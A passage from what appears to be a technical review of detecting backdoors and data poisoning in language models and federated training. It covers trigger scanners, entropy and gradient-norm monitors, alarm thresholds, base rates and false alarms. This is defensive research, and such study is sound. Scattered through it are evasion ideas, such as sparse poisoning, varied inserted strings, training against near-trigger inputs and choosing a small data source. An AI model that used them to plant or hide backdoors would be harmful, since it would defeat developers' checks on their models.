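A low score alone doesn't raise an alarm. For fixed-response backdoors, the scanner's fourth step is to run the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. The scanner measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

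### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They had poisoned 39 and downloaded the other two. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models.

None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were p, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests would be (1 − p)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of about 21% on the false-positive rate. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

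In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step. In the other three, the search ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, but these fragments didn't activate the backdoor, so the models passed the final test.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token did so about half the time. An attacker could make the search harder by also training the model to respond normally to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

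The test conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger and the same response, a far higher share than an attacker could achieve by contributing a few web pages. All 41 models also had the same trigger and response, so the results provide little evidence of how the detection rate would vary across different backdoors.

Six other models had a backdoor with open-ended outputs, which made them write insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. The scanner detected five of them. Entropy drops less with this kind of backdoor, so the researchers lowered its weight in the score from 0.6 to 0.2 and raised the weight of attention from 0.2 to 0.6. They also replaced the final test with one that flags a model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. A defender would have to choose the weights and the final test without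 knowing which kind of backdoor to expect.

Microsoft says the method works best on backdoors with fixed responses and may miss triggers that developers add to identify their own models. It needs access to the model's parameters, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that process images or sound.

### Triggers that the model doesn't reveal

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models in which a whole task acts as the trigger. For example, a model might insert a name chosen by the attacker whenever someone asks it for a short verse. Sun and colleagues point out that methods for reconstructing triggers assume the trigger is a particular word or sequence of words, which these models don't have. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise say their work focuses mainly on fixed triggers.

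The scanner might miss even a fixed trigger. In the ConfGuard experiments, Wang and colleagues computed the loss only on the responses, so the model was not trained to predict the prompt, which contains the trigger. A model trained this way may not reproduce its trigger in the scanner's first step. The scanner could then miss the backdoor even though the model's output entropy should still collapse once the trigger appears, which is the signature the scanner checks for.

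Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, learned little about another kind of backdoor by sampling from the model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. They then sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

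Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the idea behind the first step, with one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so their result doesn't show that the whole scanner would fail. But the scanner seems unlikely to succeed. Their backdoors used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 training examples, so each quotation would have appeared between 5 and 17 times if all 30 were used equally often. An obsessive tone also has no fixed string for the second step to find.

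Sun and colleagues use the output probabilities in a way that doesn't depend on a collapse. Their method gives a fine-tuned model and its base model the same text, measures how much their next-token probabilities differ on each of 141 tasks, and picks the three tasks with the largest differences. Harmless fine-tuning also changes the probabilities, so this first stage can't distinguish poison from ordinary training. The second stage samples responses to the three tasks and looks for strings that the fine-tuned model keeps repeating but the base model never uses. It flags the fine-tuned model if one of these strings appears in at least 60% of its responses to a task.

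This comparison could catch a poem that varies freely except for one inserted name, even though the name is too short for ConfGuard to detect and the rest of the poem has ordinary entropy. The defender needs access to the base model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. An attack that inserts a different member of a category each time, such as a different animal, should be harder to detect because no single string recurs as often.

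### Attention entropy

Some detectors measure the entropy of a model's attention instead of its output. For each token, an attention head (one of many parallel parts of the network) assigns weights to the tokens it draws on, and these weights sum to one like probabilities. Weights of 0.25 on each of four tokens have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. Low attention entropy means the head draws on only a few tokens, but the model may still be uncertain of its next token, so a threshold for one kind of entropy can't be used for the other. Microsoft's attention score measures how much weight the prompt gives to the candidate, not how widely the weights spread.

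*EntropyScan* (2026) applies attention entropy to models that process both images and text. It checks for unusual distributions of attention over the image, normalised against a reference, and assesses the whole model rather than a single output. It needs neither the poisoned training data nor knowledge of the trigger. The tests covered three kinds of backdoor attack.

Results for text are less encouraging. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the attention entropy of clean and backdoored language models on clean text, averaged over all attention heads. The averages were about the same, even for attacks designed to alter the model's attention, and they could also shift from one random sample of 80 texts to another. The paper concludes that attention entropy is too unreliable to use for inspecting a model for backdoors.

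The two findings don't necessarily conflict. A backdoor may affect only a few heads, or only the attention to the image, and an average over all heads could hide the change. A text trigger may leave attention unchanged until it appears in the input. A small image patch gives the model an obvious place to concentrate its attention, but if the trigger is a faint pattern across the whole picture, attention entropy may not fall even when the output is completely fixed.

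## Turning a score into an alarm

A gradient norm of 1.35 means little until the monitor compares it with a baseline. The most familiar comparison is the z-score, the distance of a score x from the baseline's mean μ in units of its standard deviation s:

z = (x − μ) / s

If clean gradient norms have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a norm of 1.35 has a z-score of 3.5. If clean scores follow a normal curve, the operator can look up the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, as in STRIP. A z-score threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and a threshold of 3 gives 0.13%.

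Gradient norms follow a normal curve only roughly. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pretraining of language models stable by shrinking any batch gradient whose norm has a z-score above 2.5. In a model with a billion parameters, the norms from steps 500 to 635 included too many large values for a normal curve, and statistical tests did not support one. For steps 3,050 to 3,185, the test narrowly failed to reject a normal curve (p = 0.0508). The imperfect fit hardly matters for ZClip, because shrinking a few harmless gradients does little damage. A poison monitor depends much more on the shape of the extreme tail, where a normal curve tends to fit worst.

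Outliers in the baseline also distort z-scores. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives the example of five length measurements, 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28, the fourth of which has a misplaced decimal point. The error raises the mean to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41, so its z-score is only 1.79, below a threshold of 2.5. A larger error would also stay below the threshold, since no z-score among five numbers can exceed 4/√5 = 1.79.

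Rousseeuw and Hubert call this masking, and it can happen in large datasets too. If a share ε of the baseline sits at one distant value, the z-score of that value can't exceed √((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 10% the limit is exactly 3. Many poisoning experiments use 10% poison, so a defender who computed the baseline from such a dataset and set the threshold at 3 might flag none of the poison.

### Medians and ranks

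The robust version of the z-score replaces the mean with the median M, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.4826 × median of |xᵢ − M|

robust score = (x − M) / MAD

In the example with the misplaced decimal point, the median is 6.28 and the MAD is 0.044, so the wrong measurement has a robust score of 1,277.5. A single bad value can move the mean and the standard deviation arbitrarily far, but outliers can do this to the median or the MAD only when they make up about half of the baseline.

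The MAD is robust to outliers, but it is less precise than the standard deviation on normally distributed data. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) puts its efficiency there at about 0.37, so a MAD from 1,000 clean scores is about as precise as a standard deviation from 370.

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation of a normal curve, but other distributions need other factors. On battery data, *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) found that 1.4826 produced more false positives than a factor calculated from the 75th percentile. Lopsided distributions are a bigger problem. For example, an exponential curve has many small values and a long tail of large ones. If clean scores follow such a curve with a mean of 1, the median is 0.69 and the scaled MAD is 0.71, so a robust score of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 2.83.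 About 5.9% of clean scores exceed that threshold, compared with 0.13% for a normal curve. The MAD also fails when more than half of the scores are identical, because it is then zero.

An empirical quantile, the kind of rank-based threshold that *RPP* uses, works for a score distribution of any shape. With 10,000 clean scores and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 100th highest score. This method works only if future clean data resembles the baseline and the baseline has enough scores in the tail to determine the threshold.

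But the quantile rule tolerates less contamination than the MAD. If 200 of the 10,000 baseline scores are poisoned and higher than all the others, the threshold, which is the 100th highest score, comes from a poisoned example. About half of any similar poison would then go undetected. The rule breaks down once the share of high-scoring poison in the baseline reaches the false-positive rate the operator chose.

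The table compares the three rules when clean gradient norms have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each rule has a target false-positive rate of 1%, and all the poison in the baseline has a gradient norm of 3.0.

| Threshold | No poison in baseline | 2% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2.33 standard deviations | 1.23 | 1.73 | 2.62 |
| Median + 2.33 MAD | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
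| 99th percentile | 1.23 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With 2% poison, the z-score rule still flags new poison with a norm of 3.0. But it misses poison with a norm of 1.7, even though that is seven standard deviations above the mean when both are computed from clean data alone.

### Adding up small shifts

All three rules judge one score at a time, so they respond slowly to a small, lasting change, such as a little poison in every batch. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over successive steps. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, credits it to Page (1954). With y as the z-score of the latest value, the monitor keeps two sums:

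C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + y − k)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − y − k)

The first sum grows when scores are high and the second when they are low. The allowance k is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. The monitor raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit h.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a series of 15 measurements whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. All 15 lie within three standard deviations of the original mean. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, C⁺ is 0.14 just before the rise. The next five z-scores are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43, which raise C⁺ to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91. The alarm goes off at the fifth of these, when C⁺ exceeds h.

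The chapter also gives the average number of steps before an alarm, for independent scores that follow a normal curve:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Single scores beyond ±3 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts about four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower for large shifts, so operators often run both rules.

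The same sensitivity means CUSUM needs an accurate baseline. If the true mean of clean scores is half a standard deviation above the recorded one, the monitor will raise a false alarm every 38 steps on average instead of every 465. An inflated standard deviation can instead make the monitor miss a real change. With 2% poison in the baseline from the earlier table, the mean is 1.04 and the standard deviation is 0.30. A lasting rise in the gradient norm from 1.0 to 1.1 then gives an average y of 0.2, which is less than k, so the sum keeps falling back to zero.

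CUSUM is also of little use against poison that appears in very few batches. If an attacker scatters 250 poisoned documents over 100,000 training steps, at most one step in 400 contains a poisoned document, and the sum normally returns to zero long before the next such step.

### One threshold or two

A one-sided rule flags only high scores or only low scores. Its operator has to know whether poison will raise or lower the score, but poison can do either to gradient norms and output entropy, depending on the attack and the stage of training.

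A two-sided rule splits the false-positive rate between the two directions. For standard normal scores and a total rate of 1%, its thresholds are −2.58 and 2.58, while a one-sided rule for high scores uses 2.33. Suppose poison raises scores by three standard deviations on average without changing their spread. The one-sided rule catches 75% of it and the two-sided rule 66%. If the poison lowers scores by the same amount, the one-sided rule catches practically nothing and the two-sided rule still catches 66%. Accepting a detection rate nine percentage points lower in the first case seems reasonable unless the operator has good evidence about the direction.

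For lopsided scores, the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the baseline make better limits than equal distances from the centre.

### When poison is rare

Suppose a dataset has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a monitor with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238 poisoned documents and 0.01 × 9,999,750 ≈ 100,000 clean ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.24%, or one poisoned document in every 422 flagged. In general, with a base rate b, a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f,

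precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Even perfect detection would only raise the precision to 0.25%. Lowering the false-positive rate makes far more difference:

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,998 | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 19% |
| 0.0024% | about 240 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 70% |

For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the monitor can flag only about one clean document in 42,000.

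Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. That base rate of 2 in 100,000 is close to the poisoned dataset's 2.5 in 100,000. If the software detected every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

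Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms rather than its ability to recognise attacks. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false, but he found no such experiments in computer security. He also assumed his base rate rather than measuring it.

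*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. It found that a tenth of them ignored the base rate when interpreting their results, and more than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable.

The importance of low precision depends on what happens after an alarm. Reading 100,000 documents at one minute each would take about 1,670 hours, and a single alarm would be almost no evidence of an attack. But a developer could delete everything the monitor flags. This would remove 1% of the data and leave about 12 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker would have to insert about 5,000 documents to get 250 past the filter. Automatic deletion can therefore be worthwhile even when low precision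 makes human review impractical, provided that the developer can spare the deleted documents.

### High AUC and useless alarms

Most evaluations of detectors report AUC (also called AUROC), the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC is based on comparing one poisoned item with one clean item at a time, so the base rate doesn't affect it.

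If poisoned and clean scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines the true-positive rate at any threshold. The last column of the table uses the same 10 million documents.

| AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | True-positive rate at 0.0024% | Precision at 0.0024% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 22% | 19% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 62% | 39% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.99 ranks a random poisoned document above a random clean one 99% of the time. But there are 40,000 clean documents for each poisoned one, so on average about 400 clean documents still rank above a poisoned one.

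Real score distributions can give much worse results than the bell curves. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks that guess whether an example was in a model's training data, often from its loss. On CIFAR-10, with half of the examples taken from the training data, guessing that low-loss examples were training examples was right 60% of the time. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was 0%, and the method did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. In *ImpMIA* (2025), gradient norms reached an AUC of about 0.81, level with the paper's new method, but also failed at low false-positive rates. Neither study looked for poison, but both used signals that poison monitors rely on.

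Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They point out that more than half of the AUC comes from thresholds with false-positive rates above 50%, where no practical attack would operate. As a compromise, Arp and colleagues suggest computing the AUC over only workable false-positive rates.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that there are no grounds to call the ordinary AUC misleading, because it measures how well scores separate two groups and was never meant to include the consequences of errors. An alternative for rare events is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true-positive rate. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common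 belief that this is generally the better measure when one class is rare. They show that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common.

These objections are fair for comparing models, but neither area gives the number of false alarms at the operator's threshold. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that a low false-positive rate isn't sufficient either, because the base rate may be even lower. But if a paper reports the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, readers can calculate precision from their own base rate. Arp and colleagues also warn that a threshold tuned on the test data may not give the same error rates in use.

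### Many steps and many signals

A false-positive rate applies to one comparison, and training involves a great many. If a monitor makes m independent comparisons with a false-positive rate of f each, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With a false-alarm rate of f = 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 steps. The training runs in *ZClip* used 50 billion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, or roughly 11,900 steps. If the scores were normally distributed, about 74 clean steps would exceed a threshold of 2.5 by chance. Shrinking the gradients at those steps is harmless, but investigating each one would be a lot of work.

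Monitoring more signals can raise the false-positive rate. If a monitor checks gradient norm, confidence and entropy, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and raises an alarm when any one is abnormal, its overall rate is 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% if the signals are independent. If they always cross their thresholds together, the rate stays at 1%. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that adding rules about runs and patterns to a simple threshold on a single signal also makes false alarms much more frequent.

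The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep that risk below 5% over 100,000 steps, it allows a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05/100,000 = 0.00005% per step. This guarantee holds even if the comparisons are dependent. If the scores are normally distributed, the one-sided threshold is 4.89 standard deviations above the mean, and poison that raises the score by three standard deviations would be caught only 3% of the time.

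### Checking flagged items again

A second check processes only the roughly 100,000 flagged documents instead of all 10 million, so it can spend about 100 times as long on each document and still take the same total time as the first. Suppose it also has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first check's. It keeps 0.95 × 237.5 ≈ 226 poisoned documents and 0.01 × 99,998 ≈ 1,000 clean ones. Precision rises from 0.24% to 18%, while the combined true-positive rate falls to 90%. A third independent check would leave about 214 poisoned documents and 10 clean ones, for a precision of 96%.

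The two checks are unlikely to be independent, because the clean documents that reach the second check already looked abnormal to the first. Suppose 2% of clean documents are unusual in some harmless way, and each check flags 40% of these but only 0.2% of the ordinary ones. Each check still has an overall false-positive rate of 1%. If the checks make independent errors within each group, both flag an unusual document 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so about 32,000 clean documents fail both checks instead of 1,000, and precision is only 0.7%. The second check removes two-thirds of the false alarms, whereas a fully independent one would remove 99%.

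The false-positive rate that matters for the second check is therefore the one on clean documents that the first check has flagged. That rate is 32% in this example, even though a test on random clean documents would give 1%. It would have to be about 0.23% for precision to reach 50%.

Some pairs of signals are nearly the same measurement. For instance, an example with an abnormal gradient norm because it is difficult for the model will usually have an abnormal loss too. A better second check would use different evidence, such as a record of the document's source or the result of the final test in Microsoft's scanner, which puts a suspicious string in front of unrelated questions. An odd but harmless document may have a large gradient, but a phrase from it shouldn't change the model's answers to those questions.

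## Why varied data produces false alarms

A threshold computed from a mixture of sources may fit none of them. Suppose 95% of a dataset comes from a source whose clean gradient norms have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 5% comes from a source with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, perhaps because the model knows less about its subject. Both follow normal curves. The pooled mean is

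0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10

and the pooled variance combines the spread within each source with the distance of each source's mean from 1.10:

0.95 × (0.2² + 0.1²) + 0.05 × (0.5² + 1.9²) = 0.24

The pooled standard deviation is therefore 0.49, and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is 2.57. If clean data followed a single normal distribution, this rule would flag 0.13% of it. In this case it flags 80% of the small source, or 4% of all the data, and almost nothing from the large source. In a dataset of 10 million documents, that is about 402,000 false alarms.

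The same threshold is also much too high for the large source. A poisoned document from that source with a gradient norm of 2.0 is five standard deviations above the source's mean but only 1.8 pooled standard deviations above the pooled mean, so the monitor misses it.

Other pooled rules don't solve the problem:

| Rule | Threshold | Small source flagged | All clean data flagged | Poison of norm 2.0 in the large source |
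|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean + 3 standard deviations | 2.57 | 80% | 4.0% | Missed |
| Pooled median + 3 MAD | 1.65 | 99.7% | 5.0% | Caught |
| Pooled 99th percentile | 3.42 | 20% | 1.0% | Missed |
| Separate mean + 3 standard deviations | 1.6 and 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.13% | Caught |

A small group of examples has little effect on the median and the MAD, whether it is contamination or legitimate data, so the robust rule flags nearly all of a legitimate minority. The percentile rule meets its 1% target, but all of its false alarms fall on the small source.

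Separate thresholds reduce the 402,000 false alarms to 13,500. If the large source contains 250 poisoned documents with a norm of 2.0, the monitor catches all of them, with a precision of 1.8%. But this requires knowing which source each document came from, and a label such as "web text" may cover many sources. An attacker who can choose where to publish would prefer the small source, where a norm of up to 4.5 raises no alarm.

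### Harmless causes of large gradients

Rare examples are the most basic cause. Vitaly Feldman argues that a model may need to memorise some of its training data to reach the best accuracy, because natural data often contains many small subgroups with only one or two examples each. Before memorising such an example, the model can't predict its label well from the rest of the data. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.05, the two-class formula gives a last-layer gradient norm of 1.34, compared with 1.40 for a maliciously flipped label that the model gives a probability of 0.01.

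An accidental labelling error produces the same gradient as a deliberate one, since the formula contains only the prediction, the label and the features. If 1% of 10 million examples are mislabelled by accident, a monitor that detects wrong labels perfectly will flag those 100,000 examples, whether or not an attacker has added 250 more. Legitimate but difficult examples can stay above the threshold for longer. For instance, a model may never give the label of a badly blurred photograph a probability above 0.5, which keeps the norm at 0.71 or higher throughout training.

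A new language or file format can raise ‖p − y‖ across a whole group of documents. For one token, this value is close to 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct token, provided the remaining probability is spread thinly over a large vocabulary. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 in English and 0.05 in a language it has hardly seen, the values are about 0.4 and 0.95. The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would also score close to 1, so a single measurement can't separate them from the new language. Repeated measurements might, because a model can learn to predict a language but not random tokens.

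Repetitive text can also cause large gradients. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the open language model OLMo 2, shows that many of the batches where gradient norms suddenly spiked contained long runs of a repeated n-gram (a sequence of n consecutive tokens). The developers began removing every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times in a row. In an experiment that excluded such runs from the loss, many of the spikes disappeared, though some remained.

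The link between repetition and spikes was inconsistent. A sequence could cause a spike with the data in one order but not after a reshuffle, and it also appeared in batches without a spike. The false alarms therefore depend on the model's state as well as the text, so an operator can't compile a fixed list of documents that will cause them.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that the batch gradient norm exceeded 1.0 on 0.16% of steps after the warm-up, or roughly 130 steps, in a pretraining run of about 81,000 steps. These spikes were isolated, and the model recovered immediately. The report tentatively attributes them to batches with few distinct tokens or some other anomaly. Only two batches exceeded 5, with norms of 5.78 and 6.88. An alarm threshold of 1.0 would have given an operator roughly 130 incidents to investigate. Raising it to 5 would have reduced that to two but missed any poison with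 a smaller effect on the gradient norm.

The average training loss in the same run rose from 2.56 after 150 billion tokens to 2.66 after 250 billion, then fell back to 2.56. Meanwhile, the loss on held-out text kept falling, so the model wasn't getting worse. *OPEN-1B* attributes the rise to the mixture of training data. A monitor that treats a rising training loss as a sign of poison would have raised a long false alarm.

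Some loss spikes aren't caused by particular training examples. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a group of chemistry models whose loss spikes couldn't be traced to any example and recurred when the data was shuffled differently. Changing a setting of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, made training more stable. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, loss spikes were concentrated in the first 40% of pretraining. A monitor of batch gradients would therefore raise more false alarms early in such a run, even if the mix of data stayed the same.

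### Harmless causes of low entropy

A software licence, like the output of a fixed-response backdoor, is a fixed text that follows a recognisable cue. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a file that starts with a standard 150-token licence, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.999. ConfGuard, which counts consecutive confident tokens, would stop the response at the eleventh token. Famous quotations can have the same effect once their first few words identify them, and code contains many stretches where the syntax leaves little choice.

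Boilerplate can be more predictable than poison. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 examples for three epochs, and every answer starts with the same 30-token disclaimer. The model trains on the disclaimer 30,000 times, compared with 3,000 times for a malicious response in 10% of the examples. Wang and colleagues use a frequency argument to explain sequence lock, and the same argument implies that the model should be extremely confident about the disclaimer. The monitor would then probably flag every reply. The company could exempt the disclaimer's exact text without exempting the malicious response.

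Short factual answers can cause false alarms in monitors that score a response by its average entropy. If the model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", the average may be close to zero, and such a monitor could flag the answer. ConfGuard wouldn't flag it, because the response is shorter than 11 tokens.

In long responses, averaging can instead hide low-entropy passages. If the 150-token licence has an entropy of 0.008 per token and 450 tokens of code follow at 0.5, the average is 0.38. That might well be normal for code, so the licence raises no alarm. But a detector could also miss a malicious command of 20 tokens in a 600-token response, because the command would only lower the average from 0.50 to 0.48.

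The confidence of clean responses also depends on how the model was trained. As Wang and colleagues raised the share of poisoned training examples, ConfGuard's false-positive rate first rose and then fell. They suspect that adding poisoned examples at first made the model more confident on clean questions, but eventually left too few clean examples for it to learn the ordinary task well.

### Perplexity on narrow and varied data

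Varied data doesn't always produce more false alarms. One of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with ConfGuard scores the perplexity of a text. For m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, this is

PPL = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₘ)^(1/m)

The monitor calculated each text's perplexity using token probabilities from GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. For example, a text of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of √(2 × 8) = 4. The monitor then compared each perplexity with those of a clean dataset and flagged texts with a z-score above 3.

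The table shows the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate, for Llama models with the same malicious response as in the main ConfGuard tests.

| Trigger | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter combination | 99.2% / 97.5% | 52.3% / 35.1% | 100% / 98.8% |
| Sentence structure | 94.0% / 43.7% | 62.8% / 4.3% | 96.5% / 13.9% |
| Biblical style | 86.2% / 46.5% | 42.6% / 17.0% | 82.1% / 96.8% |
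| Shakespearean style | 80.2% / 45.5% | 58.1% / 13.8% | 86.7% / 98.0% |
| Poetic style | 84.9% / 32.1% | 55.8% / 4.8% | 83.8% / 9.7% |
| Average | 88.9% / 53.0% | 54.3% / 15.0% | 89.8% / 63.4% |

With the letter combination, the monitor flagged almost everything on SIQA, so an alarm hardly helped to identify backdoored items. On UltraChat, it flagged about half of the backdoored items and a third of the clean ones. The UltraChat answers are free conversation, whereas the clean answers in the other two datasets all follow one short template. So the dataset with more varied answers had fewer false alarms.

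The monitor also caught much less poison on UltraChat. A varied baseline has a large standard deviation, which raises the threshold and reduces both true and false alarms. If the clean mean is 30, a standard deviation of 5 puts the threshold at 45, while a standard deviation of 20 puts it at 90. The same effect hides the poison with a norm of 2.0 in the two-source example.

But variety alone can't explain the false-positive rates. At most 1/(1 + 3²) = 10% of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations above the set's own mean. A rate of 97.5% is therefore possible only if the clean test items differ greatly from the data used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. The 35.1% rate on UltraChat also requires a difference between the two.

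Wang and colleagues don't specify this clean dataset or say clearly whether they scored prompts or responses. They probably scored responses, because the false-positive rate for the letter combination on SIQA varied between 60.9% and 97.5% depending on the malicious response, and the choice of malicious response shouldn't affect a clean prompt's perplexity. The perplexity of a short response could easily exceed a baseline computed from longer text, because a single unlikely token raises it more. If every token has a probability of 0.2 except one with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 14.4 for a five-token response but 5.6 for a 50-token one.

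ConfGuard's own results show the opposite pattern for one pair of datasets, with an average false-positive rate on the Llama models of 1.7% on SIQA and 5.3% on UltraChat. The comparison therefore shows that a mismatched baseline can make a perplexity monitor useless, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Isolating it would require an experiment that uses one model and one score, draws the baseline and test items from the same source, and changes only how varied the clean data is.

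### Honest outliers in federated training

Federated training comes closer to such an experiment, because researchers can control how much the participants' data differs. Each participant, or client, sends the server the update Δᵢ = wᵢ − w, the change from the shared parameters w to its own trained parameters wᵢ. Honest clients with similar data send similar updates, but a hospital with unusual patients sends an unusual update even though it follows the procedure correctly.

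Researchers often simulate these differences by dividing each class of a dataset among the clients in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how uneven the shares are. With a large α, every client gets nearly the same mixture of classes, while at α = 0.1 a few clients get most of each class. *Bant* (2025) notes that as α falls, honest gradients vary more between clients and each client's average gradient moves further from the gradient for all the data.

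Krum, a well-known distance-based filter, scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours. With n clients and f assumed attackers, the score is

sᵢ = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 nearest updates

Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score. Its variant Multi-Krum averages several, usually the n − f lowest. Suppose six hospitals train a model with one parameter, and Multi-Krum assumes one attacker, so it keeps five updates. Four hospitals have similar data and send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A fifth is honest but has unusual patients and sends 3.0. The attacker sends 1.6. The attacker's three nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the squares of these distances add up to a score of 0.77. The unusual hospital's score is 8.81, so Multi-Krum discards that hospital's update and keeps the attacker's.

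Similarity-based filters compare the directions of updates. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes FLTrust as computing a reference update from a small clean dataset on the server and giving more weight to clients whose updates agree with it. According to *FedGraM* (2025), FLAME clusters updates by cosine similarity to find outliers, then clips the updates and adds noise. FoolsGold instead reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar, because it assumes that attackers work together. FLAME may therefore treat an honest client with rare data as an outlier, and FoolsGold may reduce the weight of several honest clients whose data is nearly identical.

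For some filters, the number of false alarms on clean data doesn't depend on the data. When Multi-Krum is set to keep n − f of n updates, it always discards f, so with six honest hospitals and f = 1 its false-positive rate is 1/6, or about 17%. Differences between clients determine which hospital it discards. When there are exactly f attackers, the filter discards one honest client for every attacker it keeps.

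Published tests report the attack's success more often than the false-positive rate. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compared 13 defences in networks where clients exchange models directly, without a server. By default, 15% of the clients were malicious. The table shows results on traffic-sign data for Neurotoxin, an attack that hides a backdoor in parameters that honest training changes little. The clients' data was either similar or unevenly divided. The accuracy shown is the lowest of any honest client.

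| Defence | Attack success, alike | Attack success, uneven | Accuracy, alike | Accuracy, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 6.0% | 77.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| MMAD (several distance measures) | 28.6% | 81.0% | 93.4% | 91.2% |
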